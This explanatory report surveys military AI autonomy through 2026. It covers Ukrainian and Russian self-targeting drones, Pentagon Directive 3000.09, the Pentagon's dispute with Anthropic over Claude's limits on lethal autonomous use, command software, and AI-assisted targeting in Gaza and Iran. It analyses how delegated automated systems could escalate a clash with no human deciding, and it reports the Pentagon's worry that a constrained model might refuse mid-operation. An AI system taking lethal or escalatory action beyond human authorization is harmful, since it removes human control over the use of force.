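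The fighting has since stopped and resumed more than once. A ceasefire began on April 8, and on June 17 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war. It required Iran to let ships pass safely through the Strait of Hormuz but left room for dispute over who chose their route. Iran objected when the United States sent ships along a southern lane near Oman, according to Axios' *With Iran ceasefire "over," Trump shifts to battle for Hormuz* (2026). The ceasefire collapsed on July 8 after Iran attacked commercial ships. American officials told Axios that the White House felt freer to escalate because hundreds of tankers had already left the Gulf. This was the kind of political calculation the skeptics describe, and it led to more fighting.

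By early December the United States was blockading Iran's shipping and had turned back 163 vessels, and Iran's Houthi allies were fighting Saudi-backed forces in Yemen. CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reported on December 3 that Iran claimed another "non-compliant" tanker had caught fire after striking a mine. A mine is one of the simplest weapons that attack without a further order, and it can't distinguish a compliant tanker from any other. If Iran's account is true, nobody chose when each mine exploded or which ship it hit. Trump responded that day by praising the blockade for working "without even using major force".

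## Autonomous weapons in use from Libya to Ukraine

Unlike sea mines, which wait for a ship to come to them, the weapons that raise fears of flash war search for their targets. News outlets have announced their arrival several times since 2021, and by late 2026 a few armies had them, mostly in tests or small numbers. The evidence so far supports the tactical claim, because nearly all the autonomy in use covers the last seconds of an attack that a person has chosen. It counts against the predictability claim, because both armies in Ukraine have apparently sent out drones whose final choice of target nobody could check.

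### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In the spring of 2020 Libya's UN-recognized government, with Turkish help, drove Khalifa Haftar's forces back from Tripoli. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo there, reported that remotely piloted aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles over an area until it attacks. The panel added that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

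Two sentences in a long report about smuggling became world news. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) quoted the panel as writing that a Kargu-2 may have "hunted down and ... engaged" soldiers. Axios left out the word "remotely", which may only mean "from a distance" but may also mean that an operator was steering. Without that word, the sentence sounds more like a description of a robot acting alone. Axios also reported that nobody knew whether any soldiers had died.

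Nobody has since established that a Kargu-2 chose a human target in Libya. The panel's "or" leaves unclear which weapon attacked the convoys, and a drone that can work without a data link may still have had one at the time. The passage gives no date, place or casualty for a Kargu-2 attack. Its listed sources include confidential military contacts, papers from two research institutes and social media commentary. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), published by the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war center, pointed out that the panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone.

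The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could attack autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021). But The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* cited STM's description of a drone that uses machine learning to select and engage targets. Arms companies tend to promise buyers more than they admit to reporters, so neither statement is conclusive.

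### Who picks the target

Most of the autonomy in Ukraine is a response to jamming. The typical weapon is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small explosive aircraft that a pilot steers through its camera. Jamming cuts the video and control signals, often close to the target. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, cited a New York Times estimate that Russian jamming makes about 90% of Ukrainian FPV drones crash before reaching their targets.

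The table lists what armies had in use or in testing by late 2026.

| Function | Who picks the target | Where and for how long the software acts alone | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation without a satellite signal | A person, before launch | The whole flight, up to several hours, but it only steers | Regular use |
| Guidance in the last stretch | The pilot, on a video screen | The last 400 m to 2 km, for about 15 to 75 seconds | Regular use |
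| Radar-seeking munitions | The software, from a list of radar types | An area set before launch, for hours | In service for decades |
| Interceptor drones | Usually a pilot | The end of the chase, on models with AI | Wide use, mostly without AI |
| Drones that choose an object at a set location | People pick the location, software the object | One location, during the final approach | Russian tests since May 2026 |
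| Drones that search an area | The software | A stretch of territory, while the battery lasts | One reported Ukrainian test in 2024; tests in Crimea may also belong here |
| Swarms that choose targets together | The software | Unknown | Small experiments only |

A drone navigates without satellites by comparing the ground below with stored maps, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*. An error in this comparison can send a bomb to the wrong place, but the software never selects the target.

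In the last stretch of the flight, the pilot marks an object on the screen and the drone keeps flying at it even if it loses the signal. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, found that the distance at which drones could recognize a target had grown from 300 m to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in good conditions. The times in the table assume a drone flying at 100 km/h.

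Published estimates all put the hit rate with this guidance near 80%, but they differ widely on the rate without it. CSIS reported a rise from 10–20% to 70–80%. DroneXL, citing preliminary data from brigades, reported a rise from 20% to 80% with a $70 module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. Kirichenko (2025) put the starting rate at 30–50%. Differences in jamming and pilot skill along the front probably explain much of this variation. CSIS also notes that Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius", not on an exact point. Even so, an army needs far fewer drones for each hit, about seven at a hit rate of 15% but only one or two at 75%.

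It is much less clear how many drones have this guidance. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. By 2025 it was making 4.5 million FPV drones a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Janes, a defense publisher, reported that manufacturers began delivering 50,000 German-funded Shrike drones with final guidance in July 2026, about 1% of a year's output at the 2025 rate. Yet The Kyiv Independent calls such guidance "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones. That may mean that most units can get it, not that most drones carry it. The defense ministry wants AI and computer vision on 100% of frontline drones, so presumably not all of them have it yet.

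Armies have trusted radar-seeking munitions to pick their own targets for decades, because recognizing a military radar signal is much easier than telling a soldier from a farmer. Israel's Harpy flies for hours over an area that people chose and dives at a radar of a listed type when the radar transmits. A related Israeli weapon, the Harop, which an operator can also steer, has been used in fighting between two nuclear rivals. In May 2025 Pakistan's military said it had shot down Harops that India sent across the border. A ceasefire followed within days.

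Interceptor drones ram or blow up other drones. According to The Kyiv Independent, most Ukrainian models lack AI, unlike Merops, which comes from a company owned by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Pressure to add AI is growing. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Ukraine was stopping 55% of Russia's jet-powered drones in September, and that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said Russia planned to spend heavily on more of them in 2027. Interception is probably the safest task to hand over from human pilots to AI, because the targets have no crew and the fighting happens over the defender's own territory. However, it is also the task in which machines are most likely to end up fighting each other.

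Neither Russia nor Ukraine is known to have a swarm that divides targets among its members. In 2025 CSIS found only small experiments. The closest Russian claim, reported by the state news agency TASS and relayed by the Institute for the Study of War, is that AI lets one operator control several FPV drones and switch between them. That makes the operator's work easier but leaves the operator in charge.

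### Drones that chose for themselves

On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya, a cheap drone that looks like a model airplane, hit a wall in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators found that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station and then pick the exact object to hit, most likely propane tanks, on its own (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*).

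The drone had a camera and a small Nvidia computer but no antenna. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), so the drones probably did not coordinate as a swarm. The computer was unencrypted, so investigators could examine its terrain images and code that, they said, showed which kinds of object the drone would attack.

The evidence comes from one side in the war, but it is fairly good. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own. The evidence about the fatal drone itself depends more on Ukrainian officials. If they are right, it was an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, though people had made the most important choice, to attack a gas station. The drone then missed, so poor flying contributed at least as much to the three deaths as the machine's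 decisions did.

The 2024 attack near Bakhmut, in which ten Ukrainian drones reportedly hunted on their own, went further but rests on weaker evidence. The source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, who described it in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). He said the drones had no link to anyone, and Tom's Hardware quoted him as saying "everything it sees will be killed". Piloted drones sent to look afterward found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

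Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defense minister until July 2026, told the New York Times that in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea, Ukraine had tried a drone that chooses targets without a radio link. The drone had not gone into mass production, according to *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026). Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and the defense ministry maintains that a human operator makes the final decision on every target.

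The line between guiding a weapon and choosing its target is also blurring in ordinary units. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said in March that their Bumblebee drones, also from a Schmidt company, could pick out a target, lock on and attack with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("Development can no longer be stopped", 2026). It is unclear whether anyone chooses the target beforehand when no pilot is flying.

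### Replicator

The Pentagon's Replicator program is the best-known attempt to buy autonomous systems in large numbers. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced in August 2023 that it would field "multiple thousands" of cheap, expendable systems within 18 to 24 months. The Washington Times (2025) reported that only hundreds seemed to have arrived by the deadline, although the exact number is classified. If "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000, that is less than half the goal.

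T. S. Allen, who directed this first phase, considered it a success because thousands more were on contract, according to Aviation Today (2025). Besides the late deliveries, some systems were unreliable, too expensive or still only concepts when the Pentagon selected them, according to Responsible Statecraft's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Officials also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones in an attack. The Pentagon has since moved the program to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command.

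Skeptics can fairly cite Replicator against anyone who expects swarms next year, but it is weaker evidence for the predictability claim. The Pentagon wanted the software and could not get it, rather than rejecting swarms as too erratic. That kind of obstacle may disappear quickly once the software works.

### A remedy for jamming

In the skeptics' view, armies adopted autonomy to solve a narrow problem. Jamming cut the link between drone and operator a few hundred meters from the target, so engineers automated that last stretch. The war was already under way, so a mistaken attack could kill the wrong people but could not start the war. A flash war requires automated forces on both sides to meet with authority to fire, which has hardly happened in Ukraine. The self-targeting drones known so far attacked soldiers, vehicles and a gas station, none of which could respond automatically.

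Ukraine's treatment of its long-range drones matches the tactical claim almost exactly. DroneXL reported that Ukraine has deliberately kept a person choosing their targets because the drones spend hours over civilian areas. Ukraine is fighting for survival and has strong reasons to automate, yet it still limited autonomy according to how far and how long a drone would be on its own.

Russia also countered jamming without AI. It connected drones to their pilots with fiber-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect, so that a person could stay in control. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that the cables had proved far more effective than AI. A soldier in the same article called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that handled moving vehicles badly.

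Those who worry reply that the limit has nevertheless moved a long way in about two years. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), Amy McAuliffe fears that battlefield incentives will push human targeting aside completely. Longer lock-on distances already make the pilot's choice less meaningful. In October 2026 a Ukrainian soldier told Radio Svoboda that when the AI spots a target from a kilometer away and marks it with a square, the pilot may not even see the target (Kuzakov and Martyshchenko). A pilot in that position is officially in the loop, but approves whatever the AI has marked.

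The ministry's own figures are a reason for concern about unsupervised drones. Its software finds 70% of the enemy equipment visible in drone video. That figure measures how much the software misses, but not how often it wrongly marks something as a target, which is the main danger of an unsupervised drone.

A small share can also be a large number of drones. If 1% of the FPV drones that Ukraine built in 2025 had searched for their own targets, that would have been 45,000 drones, or about 120 a day.

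The public may also learn of such weapons late. In 2025, months after the attack that Kokhanovskyy later described, CSIS wrote that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. Either the attack did not happen as he told it, or CSIS's researchers, who had interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, had not heard of it. Gerald Mako points out in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that a drone without a data link leaves no operator log or video. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could reconstruct what the Russian drones did largely because some failed to explode and their computers were unencrypted.

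No runaway clash between machines has happened yet. Like the record of past wars, this is weak evidence about the next ten years, because there have been almost no occasions for such a clash. Fedorov expects war to move from remotely piloted drones to autonomous attacks, and then to "autonomous drones fighting autonomous drones". He gave no dates, and Scharre thinks such fighting across a whole front is several decades away. Scharre and Mako both worry that once one side has swarms that attack without approval, others will feel compelled to automate their defenses.

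Skeptics tend to overlook that jamming also matters before a war starts. It kills nobody, so a navy in a standoff over the strait could jam the other side's drones as a fairly mild form of pressure. The drones would then do whatever their owner had set them to do when they lost contact. In peacetime, most governments would probably choose the sensible setting, which is to fly home. Ukrainian and Russian engineers set their drones to keep going because a drone that turned back was wasted, and a commander who expected shooting within hours might do the same.

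## The Pentagon's autonomy rules and the move toward automated command

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, governs what an American drone may do after it loses contact with its operator. The directive is the best public example of a military limiting what its machines may decide, so it is a good test of the tactical claim. It supports that claim for single weapons, but it barely covers the software that assigns targets, directs whole forces and drafts campaign plans, which both the United States and China are building. The evidence on the predictability claim is mixed, because the Pentagon requires strict testing but is also under orders to adopt AI faster.

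### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version of the Pentagon's autonomy rules in November 2012. The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central rule is that designers must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not define an "appropriate" level of judgment. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. The directive does not require a person in the loop. A commander who knows what a weapon will attack, where and for how long can probably meet its requirement at launch.

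Other provisions are more concrete. A weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request instructions. Operators must be able to understand its controls and switch its functions off. Testers must try it against opponents who adapt, and look for "unanticipated emergent behavior".

Some weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The table shows how the rules treat different systems.

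| System | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Drone that attacks only the target, or the specific group of targets, that an operator chose | No |
| Supervised defense of a base or crewed ship against fast or massed attacks on it | No, if it fires at equipment and not people |
| Supervised defense of drones or uncrewed boats | No, on the same condition |
| Non-lethal measures against equipment, such as jamming | No |
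| Drone that searches an area and attacks whatever fits its target list | Yes, unless the deputy secretary waives it for urgent military need |
| Cyber weapons, mines, and software that is not part of a weapon | The directive does not apply |

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, new in 2023, fits the drones over the strait almost exactly. Software that shoots at other drones to protect its own group would need no senior review if a supervisor could stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A supervisor could hardly stop it in time in a three-minute fight, but officials below the senior review would decide whether the drones met the condition.

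The line between choosing a target and letting the weapon choose is also less clear than the table suggests. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, while a model of tank does not. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent to attack a formation that scatters before the drones arrive 20 minutes later. The directive doesn't settle whether the swarm may seek out and attack the tanks one by one.

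In other cases, only policy keeps a weapon from attacking without human approval. The American arms company Anduril sells Altius drones that can find and track targets by themselves, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. Just Security found no reports that the United States currently authorizes fully autonomous offensive weapons, and reads the directive to mean that it does not. The Pentagon has not said so directly.

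### What changed in 2023 and 2026

The 2023 revision was modest. It expanded the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but Breaking Defense, a defense news site, found no major new limits. Horowitz, then at the Pentagon, had said in 2022 that the basic approach was sound. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for missing a chance to clear up the ambiguity about human judgment.

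In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive again by September 3 and to review it every year. No new version was publicly known by early December, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force. The memorandum calls for reliable, controllable AI and for an end to the "undue bureaucracy" that slowed its adoption.

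The memorandum also rescinded Biden's 2024 order on AI in national security "and associated guidance", which included a ban on removing the human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The new memorandum does not repeat the ban, although a later policy or the classified annex may. The principle in the fiscal 2025 defense act still stands, but one fewer written rule now supports the claim of human control.

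Congress may make the central rule harder to change. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee had put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft defense bill for fiscal 2027. A statute would stop a defense secretary from dropping the phrase, but not from interpreting it loosely.

### The dispute with Anthropic

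A dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic shows what a military asks for when it buys AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon had used a government version of Anthropic's model, Claude, since March 2025, under terms that barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those terms and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

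In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He accepted that the Pentagon, not companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

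Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" at a meeting on February 24, 2026, but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the military. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he would either label the company a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from defense work, or use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Todd Blanche, speaking for the Justice Department, later said that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

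Anthropic did not agree. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which the Pentagon made under two laws. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views, while noting that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as still open in November.

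None of this proves that the Pentagon wanted Claude to pick targets. In January, Hegseth had ordered an "any lawful use" clause for every AI contract, and a skeptic can fairly say the quarrel was about who sets the limits. Directive 3000.09 would still apply to any weapon that used Claude. But the directive is a policy, not a law, so the Pentagon can rewrite or waive it, and the clause would then permit whatever the new policy allowed.

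The case fits poorly with the predictability claim. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for a particular use, and the Pentagon insisted on keeping the option. The government also conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the Pentagon evidently buys software whose workings nobody fully understands, at least for uses other than weapons.

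But the Pentagon also worried about predictability in another sense, fearing that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. The appeals court's majority took this fear seriously. Commanders want software that behaves predictably, and for many of them this includes never refusing. A military can therefore dislike unpredictable weapons and still remove a limit that might have stopped a bad attack.

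### From single weapons to campaigns

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, written after Trump's June order, argues that the important autonomy is moving from the weapon to the software that commands it. This software combines sensor reports, assigns targets and keeps track of hundreds or thousands of drones. CSIS expects that it will soon be able to select and attack targets without a person in the loop. That would make it an autonomous weapon under the directive's definition, but in practice officials still apply that definition to drones and missiles.

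The American effort, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), is a plan to connect the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the services and their allies. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg effectively made the Maven Smart System the backbone of this plan. Maven gathers intelligence and helps staff find targets. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps are each still building their own systems on top of Maven or beside it.

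| Program | What the software does | What people decide | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | Combines intelligence and proposes targets | Each strike | Fielded |
| Joint Fires Network, US Indo-Pacific Command | Passes targets to suitable weapons in any service | Which weapon fires, and whether | Prototype |
| Next Generation Command and Control, US Army | Gives units a shared picture and links their weapons | Orders and strikes | Prototype |
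| Thunderforge, US planning agents | Drafts campaign plans and tests them in simulation | Which plan to adopt | Prototype |
| Common software for all American drones | Assigns tasks to drones of any make | Not yet settled | CSIS proposal |
| Virtual commander, China's National Defense University | Makes all the decisions for one side in a simulated campaign | Nothing within the simulation | Laboratory |
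| Chinese "intelligentized" command | Assesses the situation and suggests actions | Orders, by officers and party committees | In development; extent in use unknown |

Thunderforge is the American project that reaches highest in the chain of command. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit hired Scale AI for it in March 2025. The project is meant to help staff in the Indo-Pacific and Europe plan for a whole theater, the region under one senior commander. Scale AI promotes the idea as "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. Just Security notes that it is unclear where such agents would fall under the directive.

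In a 2025 Air Force experiment, software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. That speed suggests why planners are tempted to automate this work. But a general who described the results said that not all of the software's plans were workable, which suggests why planners don't simply hand over the job.

Funding has grown faster than the software has developed. The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million. The request for fiscal 2027 was about $54 billion, 240 times as much, though most of the effort so far has gone into buying drones.

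In September 2026 Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' drone programs under one four-star officer. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes a plan for it to begin operating by October 1, 2027. Congress has to authorize such a command, although according to the memo Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act. The command's approved mission is to field cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in quantity, and nothing in it would let software decide on attacks.

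China's leaders are more ambitious, at least on paper. The government's 2019 defense white paper said "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon, following an era of war centered on networks. In 2017 Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, wrote about officers who expected a battlefield "singularity", when fighting becomes too fast for human minds. They foresaw people moving out of the loop in many engagements while keeping control of the war as a whole.

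The virtual commander, which researchers at the National Defense University's joint operations college described in 2024, is the most striking Chinese project to become public. They built it because senior officers were rarely free to take part in large simulations, and they kept it in the laboratory. Singer's study of Chinese procurement requests found none for AI in nuclear decisions, which also suggests that the army's interest in AI does not extend to the decisions its leaders care about most.

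### What holds delegation back

Testing is the main American safeguard. A weapon that learns from data can behave differently after each update, and the directive requires a new senior review when its algorithms or targets change substantially. Before fielding, officials must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it goes wrong. These rules make a badly erratic weapon unlikely to reach American forces in peacetime.

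However, the directive defines minimizing failure only as reducing mistaken attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The level considered acceptable can change when a war is going badly. Testers also still have no access to the enemy's software.

Commanders' legal responsibility is another restraint. Officers who authorize an autonomous weapon must follow the law of war and their rules of engagement, and few would want to answer for an attack they could not have foreseen. This restraint works best when one officer clearly made the decision, and it weakens as more people and programs are involved. In Just Security's example of the scattered tanks, lawyers could not easily say whether the commander who approved the original formation would be responsible for an unlawful attack on a tank found later.

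In China the restraint is political. The Communist Party controls the army through party committees and political officers who share authority with commanders, and Xi Jinping has removed many senior generals. A leadership that distrusts its officers has little reason to trust software those officers control. But it might welcome software that lets Beijing see and direct distant units without going through their officers, which Horowitz sees as the appeal of automation to dictators generally.

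### What pushes toward it

The most familiar pressure toward automation is competition over speed. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that some American defense leaders think the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Trump's June memorandum accuses those competitors of using AI with little regard for human oversight, and CSIS warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". Chinese officers read such statements too, and each side can cite the other's plans as a reason to go faster, even though both are mostly at the prototype stage.

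Lost communications create a narrower but stronger pressure to automate. In a war over Taiwan, both sides would jam radio links and attack satellites, and units that could not act without instructions might be useless. Jamming in Ukraine has already led engineers to automate the last stretch of a drone's flight. The equivalent for a whole campaign would be software that keeps assigning targets after it loses its connection to headquarters.

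There may also be too few staff to check every target. CSIS estimates that one strike by a small first-person-view drone in Ukraine takes three to six people. If 1,000 drones each reported one possible target every ten minutes, staff would have to check 100 targets a minute. At 30 seconds per target, this would take 50 people working constantly. Ten people would have only six seconds per target. Human approval would then mean very little, even if a rule still required it for every attack.

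These pressures are weaker in a crisis than in a war. Before any shooting starts, there is no long list of targets to attack, communications mostly work, and a mistaken attack is worse than a missed opportunity. A government could therefore allow a good deal of autonomy in wartime and very little during a standoff. It is unclear whether commanders who expected an attack would accept the tighter limits.

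### Whether small delegations add up

Skeptics can argue that a flash war would require automation up to the theater level. For a clash between drones to continue after they run out of missiles and grow into a war at machine speed, software would have to send more forces, choose new targets far from the first clash and keep doing both without human orders. No known system has that authority, and the programs in the table are far from having it. This argument is stronger than the claim that autonomy will stay tactical, because it holds even if some operational tasks are automated.

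Those who worry about flash war reply that nobody has to grant such authority in one step. Suppose that one side in the strait has made four separate decisions:

1. Armed drones may defend their own group while a supervisor watches.
2. Coastal missile batteries switch to automatic mode if many aircraft approach at once.
3. Command software sends airborne reserves to replace any drones that are lost.
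4. A cyber unit's software may disable any radar that is guiding an attack on the drones.

Each decision is defensible, and none would require senior review under the American directive. The drones and batteries fall under exemptions for defense, the command software might not count as a weapon, and the directive excludes cyber operations. But when sunlight glints off a wing, the drones fire, the batteries join in, reserves arrive with fresh missiles, and the other side's coastal radars go dark. Nobody decided that the force should respond this way, yet the opposing commanders could reasonably take it for the start of an invasion.

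This is still far short of a theater at war. The reserves in the air would soon run out too, and attacks on ports or air bases would need an order. The example also assumes that nobody examines the four decisions together, but senior commanders normally approve the rules of engagement for drones and batteries in the same area. Those rules govern who may fire, however, so they don't cover the software that moves the reserves. A simple precaution would be to require a person's order before any reserves join a fight that machines began.

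CSIS wants the Pentagon to extend its definition of an autonomous weapon to software that directs other weapons. That would bring the reserves' software under review and perhaps reveal how it interacts with everything else. CSIS also wants the United States to build such software as fast as possible, arguing that the first country to have it will gain an advantage comparable to that of the first nuclear weapon. If the Autonomous Warfare Command is created, its commander might be the officer best placed to notice the combined effect of the separate delegations, but would also be under the most pressure to delegate more. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its candidate for commander by January 7.

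## AI targeting and advice in the wars in Gaza and Iran

The best reply to the political-choice claim is that even if people make every important decision, software can affect a war by supplying their facts, options and deadlines. The wars in Gaza and Iran support this reply well for decisions about single targets. They are much weaker evidence about decisions to start or widen a war, because in both cases leaders had already chosen to fight.

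### From sensor data to a ranked list

The best-documented decision-support system is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System. It works roughly as follows, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*:

1. The system collects radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other intelligence.
2. It combines them into one picture of the battlefield.
3. Staff ask for a type of target, such as missile batteries, and the software lists candidates and ranks them by importance.
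4. For a chosen target, the software suggests which unit should attack, with what munition and from what direction.
5. An officer approves, changes or rejects the strike.
6. Afterward the software reviews the damage reports and draws up a new list within minutes.

People choose what to look for and approve each strike, but the software has already sorted everything on their screens. An officer can reject a bad target on the list, but will find it much harder to notice that the software left out a warning.

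Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that Maven had replaced "eight or nine systems" that commanders used to consult. This saves a great deal of time, but a combined display may hide disagreements that an officer could see by consulting the systems separately.

Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. The software has probably improved since then, and its use had spread to more than 100,000 personnel by September 2026 (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

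### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israel's army had used a program called Lavender to pick out people to kill in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, based on how closely their data resembled that of known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects.

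According to these officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found about 90% of them correct, and then let staff adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying data. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

The Israeli military denied this. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful. No outsider has examined the program or its records. The officers' account is fairly credible because it is detailed and counts against their own side, but the figures come only from them.

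If a 10% error rate held for the whole list of 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have approved every name in about five working weeks. Fifty officers could have spent an hour on each name in about 18 weeks, which an army of that size could have managed. So if the account is right, Lavender made very short approvals possible, but commanders chose to accept them.

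That was a human choice, as a skeptic can reasonably say, but commanders made it once for thousands of cases. The officer with 20 seconds was then formally in the loop but had little to decide.

### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the 2026 war against Iran, or about 340 a day. Klare reports that, according to senior officials, Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Much less is public about Israel's software in the same war.

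A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but different teams can check different targets at the same time. If each target took a team of analysts and lawyers 30 minutes, 21 teams working around the clock could review them all. The number of targets is therefore not proof that officers skipped the checks, and the public does not know how long they spent. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a hearing in Washington in September still thought review could fall behind.

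### The school in Minab

On February 28, the first day of the war, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media put the dead at 168, most of them children. Other counts range from about 120 children to more than 170 people in all. The school was on the same block as buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Those buildings were a lawful target, according to Just Security.

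Within two weeks, American investigators preliminarily concluded that the United States had carried out the strike using outdated targeting data, according to reporting summarized in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). The building had once been part of the base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list.

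Accounts differ on AI's role in the school strike. Klare writes that, by Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school was on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. But he also cites officials who told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials who said that the compound had probably been on a list people had compiled over decades, and that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* also considers Claude unlikely to have been the main cause.

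People, not AI, most likely put the school on the list. This conclusion is provisional because the Pentagon had not released its findings as of mid-September. In *USA/Iran*, Amnesty International asks investigators to establish how the military may have used AI at each step, including the intelligence assessment and the choice of precautions.

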